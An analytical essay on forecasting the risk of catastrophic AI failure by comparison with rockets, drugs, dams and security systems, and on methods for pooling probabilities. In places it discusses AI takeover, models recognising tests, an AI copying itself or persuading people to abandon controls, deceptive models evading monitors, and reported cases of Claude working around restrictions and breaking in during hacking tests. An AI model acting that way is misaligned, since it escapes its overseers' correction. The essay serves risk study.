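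Yudkowsky would answer that the situation changes, because a model only slightly more capable than the last could be the first able to take over. Both sides may be right, since a small technical step can greatly change the consequences of a failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge used familiar methods too, but it was light and narrow enough for the wind to destroy it.

Engineers can't test a rocket's full flight to orbit on the ground, but AI developers can run a complete model millions of times before they release it. In this respect AI is closer to chips or ordinary software. But no test can safely include a real opportunity to take over the world. Developers can only simulate one, and the model may recognise that it is fake.

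Researchers disagree about how often current models recognise a test. In AISI's test, Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered the possibility that it was being tested. But *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who had spent six months building alignment tests full time, argues that leading models are not very aware of being tested, and that people sometimes mistake other behaviour for awareness. Both claims can be true, because a model that constantly suspects a test may be no better at telling tests from real work. If so, present tests are more informative than AISI's result suggests, though a more capable model might still learn to tell the difference.

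**Repair.** AI models run on computers that people can reach, so they should be much easier to fix than space probes. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. A model would be like a probe in this respect only if it could copy itself to other computers or persuade people not to use their controls. Its developers would then be in a similar position to Viking 1's controllers, who lost contact with the lander and could not restore it.

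Security systems face an opponent, and their record suits an AI's safeguards better than its training. An analyst could judge the training by some other record, much as the FAA uses different classes of past cases for different phases. The results would still interact, because an opponent could make tests and controls less reliable than they seem.

**Tested theory.** *Irretrievability* emphasises how much NASA knew when it lost Mars Observer. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, exact knowledge of the relevant physics, a good grasp of how gases and metals behave, and years to think about what might go wrong. Yudkowsky compares AI developers with medieval alchemists, who had no such knowledge and never came close to turning lead into gold.

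Drugs are the best counterexample to Yudkowsky's emphasis on theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Weak theory is one reason most new drugs fail, but few cause disasters, because developers test them in stages. Theory therefore matters less than Yudkowsky suggests where staged testing works, but people disagree about whether staged testing would work for superintelligence.

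**Spread of harm.** A rocket company can get a licence even if its rocket will probably fail, because regulators judge danger to the public separately from mission success. The company must map the places where a launch would expose a member of the public to a risk of one in a million or more. If it relies on a system that ends the flight when the rocket goes off course, the onboard part of that system must have a designed reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. Proving that by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure.

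Many AI failures harm no bystanders, like a rocket that falls into an empty sea, and Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue. MIRI expects a failed superintelligence to harm everyone, and in that case no area would be remote enough to contain the failure. Dams and live vaccines are the cases in the table closest to MIRI's scenario, since their failures can hurt people who never agreed to use them, but even those failures left most of the world unharmed.

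### The developers matter too

The table mostly describes systems, but the FAA would also consider who builds them. AI companies release models often and correct them afterwards, which resembles the "fail fast" approach. This would group them with the firms that lose more of their early rockets. The AI companies could reply that they work this way because their failures have had minor consequences so far, and that they would take more care with a dangerous model. Anthropic's decision to suspend live internet access in its tests is some evidence for this, though it came after the incidents.

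A developer's experience is just as hard to judge. The FAA's guidance mentions a test under which developers count as experienced if they have built at least one vehicle that fails no more than a third of the time. The leading AI companies would easily pass a similar test for chatbots. But the FAA does not count experience launching rockets as experience returning spacecraft to Earth, and a superintelligence might differ from a chatbot at least as much as those two tasks differ from each other.

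Yudkowsky thinks NASA's staff were far more careful than AI executives are. Even the Chernobyl reactor's engineers had a written theory of why it should not explode, and handbooks in the control room, and the reactor ran for years before it exploded. The contrast with AI companies is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders see little of what those companies do internally. An AI company's engineers may also be more careful than its executives, so comparing the executives with NASA's engineers may exaggerate the difference.

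### Who favours which comparison

Yudkowsky uses Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line to illustrate different difficulties, and thinks AI has all of them at once. If he is right, the failure rate of any single class in the table would be too low an estimate for AI. But AI also has advantages that probes lack, such as cheap testing of the complete system, so an estimate based only on the worst feature of each class will be too high.

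Carlsmith instead uses the Moon landing to emphasise rehearsal. Garriga-Alonso and Anthropic give more weight to earlier AI releases, which are technically the most similar cases and include no catastrophe. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that comparison, and Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for many years before he wrote about Viking 1. None of this makes them wrong, but they all knew what their favoured cases implied before choosing them. A useful check is to ask whether supporters of a comparison would still consider the cases similar to AI if those cases had the opposite record.

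A better way to settle the disagreement is to agree on which discoveries would make one comparison more suitable than another.

| If people found that | AI would most resemble |
|---|---|
| Models behave in use as they do in tests, and people can always correct them | Chips and ordinary software |
| Harm appears early, while few people are exposed, and stops when use stops | Drugs |
| A model looks for gaps in its safeguards | Security systems |
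| Nobody can correct a model once it is running | Space probes |
| One failure can injure many people who never used the system | Dams above towns |

More than one of these could be true. Some are already partly true, since Claude has worked around restrictions to finish tasks. An AI could move from one row to another as it becomes more capable, so a comparison that fits this year's models may not fit next year's.

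The FAA has a rule for detecting when risk estimates are wrong. If a rocket's two latest failures are *N* flights apart and the predicted risk for the latest flight was *P*, the company should review its method if *N* is less than 1 / (1.5*P*). With a predicted risk of 8%, a gap of eight flights or fewer would trigger a review. AI developers could set a similar rule for lesser failures, and state in advance how many would make them abandon a comparison with safer technologies.

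Such a rule would be useless if developers counted only catastrophes, because there might be no further attempts after the first one. The FAA counts a fault that did no damage as a failure if it could send debris outside the planned area on a later flight of a similar vehicle. By that standard, Claude's break-ins during hacking tests would count as failures even if they did little harm. But the FAA considers only vehicles of similar capability, and an AI developer would also have to consider what the same behaviour could do in a more capable model.

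Developers would also have to decide when an attempt begins. The FAA counts flights from liftoff, which leaves out New Glenn's explosion on the launch pad. Counting AI attempts from public release would leave out the January 2026 break-in, which happened while the model was still in testing.

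## How to combine competing reference classes

AI may resemble security systems in one respect and drugs in another, and the records of those two classes suggest very different chances of disaster. Someone advising a company or a government still needs one probability, or at least a defensible range. *Pooling* means combining estimates from several reference classes into one. Different pooling methods can give answers more than 20 times apart from the same two estimates.

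### Evidence that base rates improve forecasts

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After a year's work, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculums, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

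Fox knew all this when he wrote down an estimate of about two years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and no school ever used the book. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the second forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence. The story better illustrates how someone can know a base rate and not think to apply it.

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take. Kahneman and Daniel Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique, basing their forecast on their plan for the project and neglecting the statistics of earlier projects.

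Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each missed its forecast, and uses those misses to adjust the new forecast. Suppose half of comparable railways overran their budgets by more than 40%. A planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 40% to the estimate, and one who wants better odds adds more. Flyvbjerg describes the first practical use, on British transport projects that included Edinburgh's trams and London's Crossrail railway.

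Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with 50 large projects from an earlier government study. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

Park also looked at 68 American projects, whose planners did not use the method. British planners had aimed for half of their projects to finish within budget, and 62% did. American planners had aimed for 70%, and 53% did. There were so few British projects that luck could easily explain the difference from 50%, so their budgets were about as reliable as the planners intended. The American shortfall is probably too large to be luck.

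This is fairly good evidence for the method, but it has gaps. Park could not check the older projects because the government had not kept their records. The newer group contains only projects that finished before 2019, which leaves out the slowest. Crossrail, for example, opened in 2022, years late and billions of pounds over budget. Lower overruns also show only that budgets became more realistic, since planners can reduce overruns by asking for more money.

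Individual British projects still finished between 58% under budget and 176% over. The base rate corrected the average error but did not make any single forecast precise, which is a serious limitation for someone with only one project.

Park records a disagreement between the method's two main advocates. Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would help much where planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. Kahneman thought it would if an independent agency did the checking, because past results are the same whatever the planner's motives. The British figures mildly support Kahneman's view. The same question arises when an AI company estimates the risk of its own product.

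Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly positive but mixed results. The method did well early in a project, when planners know few details. In a study of Turkish public buildings, other statistical methods beat it once the design was complete. It did little for Icelandic road planners because their forecasts were already good. In a study of 57 hydropower projects, it would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

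Cantarelli and colleagues cite some critics who think complexity and honest error, rather than optimism, cause most overruns, and others who object that adjusting for past overruns doesn't explain them. A base rate can improve a forecast even if both objections are right, but the second matters if the new case differs from the old ones in whatever caused the overruns.

Political forecasting is closer to predicting one-off events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters gave probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Less than an hour of training, including how to use base rates, improved their accuracy by 6 to 11%.

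The measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Trained forecasters did better when they reported using a comparison class, but they decided when to use one and may have chosen questions that suited it. The gain from training may also have come from other topics in the course, such as averaging and common biases.

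Political crises differ from one another, so this result answers people who think base rates are useless for unusual events. But it reveals little about rare disasters, because if a disaster doesn't happen, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both get almost perfect Brier scores, even though the first is a hundred times higher.

### Estimating a rate from a few cases

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. This works badly for small samples, because it treats anything that has not yet happened as impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction in the 18th century. After *s* failures in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt fails is

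(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For the 18 failures in 40 first flights of new rockets, Laplace's rule gives 19/42, or 45%, the same as the simple rate to the nearest percentage point. The rule makes more difference for the eight first nuclear tests. All eight devices exploded, so the simple rate of complete duds is zero, but Laplace's rule gives one in ten.

The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before we see any cases, so it starts at 50%. That may be reasonable for a new rocket, but it is far too high for the chance that a new toaster burns down a city. For AI, the rule gives a 4.5% chance of catastrophe after 20 safe releases and 0.5% after 200, so the answer depends mainly on how one counts releases.

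When there have been no failures, analysts can instead estimate the highest plausible failure rate. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would make a record of no failures unlikely. The 3% limit for a hundred safe releases came from this *rule of three*.

The result is an upper limit, and reading it as an estimate can mislead people. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule for some side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

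*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who finds no cases of harm to ask how carefully the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The early fialuridine trials, for example, found no obvious liver damage in 43 patients. The rule of three would have put the risk at no more than about 7%, but only for the few weeks those patients took the drug.

The rule also needs independent attempts. Twenty independent releases without a catastrophe would put the limit at 14%. If the releases are so alike that they provide only as much information as four independent ones, the limit rises to 53%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for samples this small, so both figures come from the full formula.)

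### Borrowing information from similar classes

An analyst with several related classes could merge them or keep them apart. The documentation for Stan, a statistical program, calls these complete pooling and no pooling. It also describes *partial pooling*, in which the program estimates how similar the classes are and moves each class's rate part of the way towards the overall average. One simple version is

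(*s* + *km*) / (*n* + *k*)

where *m* is the average rate across the classes and *k* measures how much weight to give it. The average counts as much as *k* extra cases would. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *m* is one half and *k* is 2.

In the Federal Aviation Administration's example, ten of 14 flights failed in the riskiest group of new rockets, as did nine of 53 in the other two groups combined. The overall failure rate was 28%.

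| *k* | Riskiest group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 71% | 17% |
| 2 | 66% | 17% |
| 10 | 53% | 19% |
| 50 | 38% | 23% |

The smaller group moves further because it has less evidence of its own. An analyst with many classes can estimate *k* from how much their rates vary, but an analyst with only two is mostly guessing at it.

Nuclear risk analysts faced this problem decades ago because serious reactor accidents are too rare to count directly. Martz and Bryson (1983) proposed a related way to combine what they called "more or less applicable" sources of data. Analysts have even less data for an unrecoverable AI failure. If AI has no relevant cases of its own, *n* is zero and the formula returns *m*, the average of the other classes. The analyst must therefore assume from the start that AI belongs with those classes.

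### Mixing the engineers' estimate with a base rate

Builders usually have their own estimate of the risk, based on the details of the design. Throwing it away wastes information, but the Space Shuttle shows the danger of trusting it completely. Cross and Vesely suggest a compromise for new rockets:

*p* = (1 − *f*)*p*₀ + *f* *p*ₑ

Here *p*₀ is the engineers' estimate for a mature rocket, and *p*ₑ is the failure rate for an early flight, estimated from history. The weight *f* runs from 1, for a design that gets no credit for testing or past use, to 0, for one whose early faults engineers have already removed.

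Cross and Vesely illustrate *f* with upper-stage engines. If an engine's history earns it credit for five flights, its estimated risk falls by 88%, so *f* is 0.12. They do not work through the formula for a whole rocket, but their other figures allow it. Their risk for a first flight is 0.134, and their risk after ten good flights, 0.013, can stand in for the engineers' estimate. The result is

0.88 × 0.013 + 0.12 × 0.134 = 0.0275

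or about 1 in 36. This is twice the engineers' figure, and more than half of it comes from the base rate, despite the base rate's small weight.

When engineers are very confident, *p*₀ hardly matters. Shuttle managers put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000, while the safety officer's count of solid-fuel rocket failures implied 1 in 25. Giving the officer's figure a weight of only 0.12 would have produced a combined estimate of about 1 in 200. That is nearly 500 times the managers' figure, though NASA later estimated that the risk had been higher still.

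Anyone using the formula therefore has to justify a value for *f*. Cross and Vesely want engineers to do this with evidence, such as which historical failures they have dealt with and what extra tests they have run. Cross and Vesely also warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen before. An AI developer could document the same things, but has no record like that of early rocket flights to help judge how much credit a given amount of testing deserves.

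### Averaging classes that disagree

Suppose one reference class implies a 0.1% chance of disaster, another implies 50%, and an analyst trusts them equally. The simple average is about 25%. The other common method averages the *log-odds*, which are the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, which gives 1/999 for the first class and 1 for the second. Averaging their logarithms is equivalent to taking the square root of their product, which gives odds of about 0.032, or a probability of about 3%.

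A factor of eight between two reasonable methods is enough to change a decision. The gap is wider with 90% of the weight on the safer class, where simple averaging gives 5% and averaging log-odds gives 0.2%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average of the probabilities. If one of several models is right, and nobody knows which, the chance of disaster is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by each model's chance of being right. This is the simple average if the models are equally likely to be right. It is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

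Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. One could rescale the three figures, but then an event's probability would depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

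Commenters on the essay defended averaging log-odds with evidence from forecasting. They reported that it beat simple averaging on yes-or-no questions on the prediction site Metaculus. One commenter simulated experts who watch the same stream of information but stop at different times. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme probabilities. Averaging log-odds did better in this simulation because it gives extreme forecasts more influence.

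Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The simple average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Averaging log-odds gives about 1 in 20 million. But a reply described a question with identical numbers in which the tenth person is the only one who has looked up the answer, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which situation they are in.

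Neither method works if the sources have independent evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, study different evidence and arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Their combined evidence favours it by nine to one, so the right answer is 10%, but any average of their estimates is 25%.

Averaging log-odds therefore suits a group of forecasters who share most of their information and have a good record, while a simple average suits rival assumptions of which only one can be true. Disagreements about reference classes are usually disagreements between rival assumptions. For example, the record of drugs is relevant if people can always withdraw a faulty AI, and mostly irrelevant if they can't. An analyst who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should not let the reassuring class lower the estimate to 3%.

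Splitting a disaster into steps and using a different reference class for each is often better than averaging whole classes. For example, AI could resemble chips in how many faults survive testing and space probes in how hard those faults are to fix.

### A worked example for AI

The chain below has four steps, and each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four gives the chance of an unrecoverable failure. The percentages are illustrative. All are invented except those in the first row, which loosely follow the records of approved drugs, 32% of which later had a notable safety problem, and of new chips, 95% of which needed a redesign.

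| Step | Optimistic | Cautious | Cautious result if this step alone is optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious fault remains after testing | 30% | 90% | 3.8% |
| The fault shows in the critical setting | 10% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Nobody catches it in time | 10% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Nobody can undo the harm | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| All four | 0.003% | 11% | |

The optimistic result is about 1 in 33,000 and the cautious one about 1 in 9. They differ by a factor of 3,750, even though few of the inputs look outlandish.

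The last step affects the result most because its two values differ by a factor of 50. If everyone agreed that its value lay between 10 and 50%, it would matter no more than the second or third step. But a wide range is fair because people disagree so much about this step. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects developers to survive many failures, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a single failure with superintelligence to be final.

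The first step matters least, because even if a serious fault were certain to remain, the optimistic result would rise only to 1 in 10,000. The records of new rockets, satellites and chips mostly concern this step. They are good reason to expect faults, but someone who accepts them completely can still believe disaster is very unlikely.

Developers who want to reduce the risk should start with whichever of the four percentages is easiest to halve, because halving any one of them halves the result.

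The chain covers one release and one route to disaster. A 1% risk per release becomes almost 10% over ten independent releases, and someone could still do great harm by misusing a model with no faults. Splitting an event into more steps also tends to make it look less likely, because each step multiplies the result by a number below one and people seldom give a step a probability as high as 99%. An analyst can guard against this by checking whether a shorter chain gives a very different answer.

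### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Faults that survive testing are harder to detect than typical faults, so monitors will probably miss them more often. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and the steps of this chain may also fail together.

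One hidden cause can also affect several steps at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is deliberately deceiving its developers. If it is, each of the last three steps has an 80% chance of going wrong, and if it isn't, each has a 5% chance. The average for each step is 12.5%, and multiplying three of those gives 0.2%. But the correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.051

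That is 5.1%, or 26 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the deceptive case. Here an analyst would learn more by studying how likely deception is than by refining the average for each step.

Uncertainty about the inputs creates the same problem. An analyst who can't choose between the two columns of the table could average each row and then multiply, which gives 1.4%. Averaging the two final results gives 5.6%. The first method is appropriate if the rows are unrelated, and the second if one column, either the optimistic or the cautious one, is right in every row. The second seems more realistic, because good monitoring, honest models and plenty of time would improve several rows together. Averaging the log-odds of the two results would give 0.2%.

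### The chance that the model is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the chain itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate gives only the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is correct. The full chance is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

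Ord and colleagues defend the one-in-a-thousand figure with data on how often journals withdraw papers. In medicine, the withdrawal rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never withdrawn, so serious errors are probably more common than that rate suggests.

"Probing the Improbable" sorts errors into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he greatly underestimated the age of the Earth, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model. Errors of calculation are common even when lives depend on the result. For example, hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

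For example, physicists assessing the safety of a particle collider in New York State calculated that it had less than a two in a billion chance per year of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, which is over a million times the risk they calculated.

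Five years after the collider started running, other researchers found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it had not. Correcting the flaw lowered the estimated risk even further, to below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument for safety therefore does not mean that the danger is real, and Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate.

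When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, extra uncertainty tends to raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. With moderate estimates, it could just as well lower the risk. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take such reports at face value, the estimate in their example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

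Their equation has the same form as NASA's. The weight *f* corresponds to the chance that the engineers' argument is flawed, and the early-flight rate corresponds to the risk if that argument is flawed. Rocket engineers can take this risk from launch history, but AI developers have to guess it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four-step chain leaves out something important, and a 5% chance of disaster if it does. The cautious result barely changes, from 11.3% to 10.6%. The optimistic result rises from 0.003% to 0.5%, almost all of it from the chance that the chain is wrong. The chance of a serious omission would have to be below about 1 in 1,700 to avoid doubling the original 0.003%, which would require the chain to be more reliable than a typical scientific paper.

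A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists used three arguments to show that the Large Hadron Collider would not make dangerous black holes. The first was that any black holes would decay at once. The second was that cosmic rays might make black holes naturally, and these have evidently done no harm. For the collider's black holes to be dangerous when natural ones are harmless, black holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly, and physicists expect them to keep it. The third was that, even if black holes did not decay at once and did lose their charge quickly, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that still exist. Arguments that an AI is safe are harder to make independent of each other, because many of them assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

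Ord and colleagues also recommend asking one team to argue that the risk is real, and checking whether a method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. AI developers could do the second check for part of the chain. If they believe they catch nine in ten serious faults before any harm occurs, their incident records should show roughly that rate. Small incidents are a much weaker check on the last step, because developers can nearly always reverse them.
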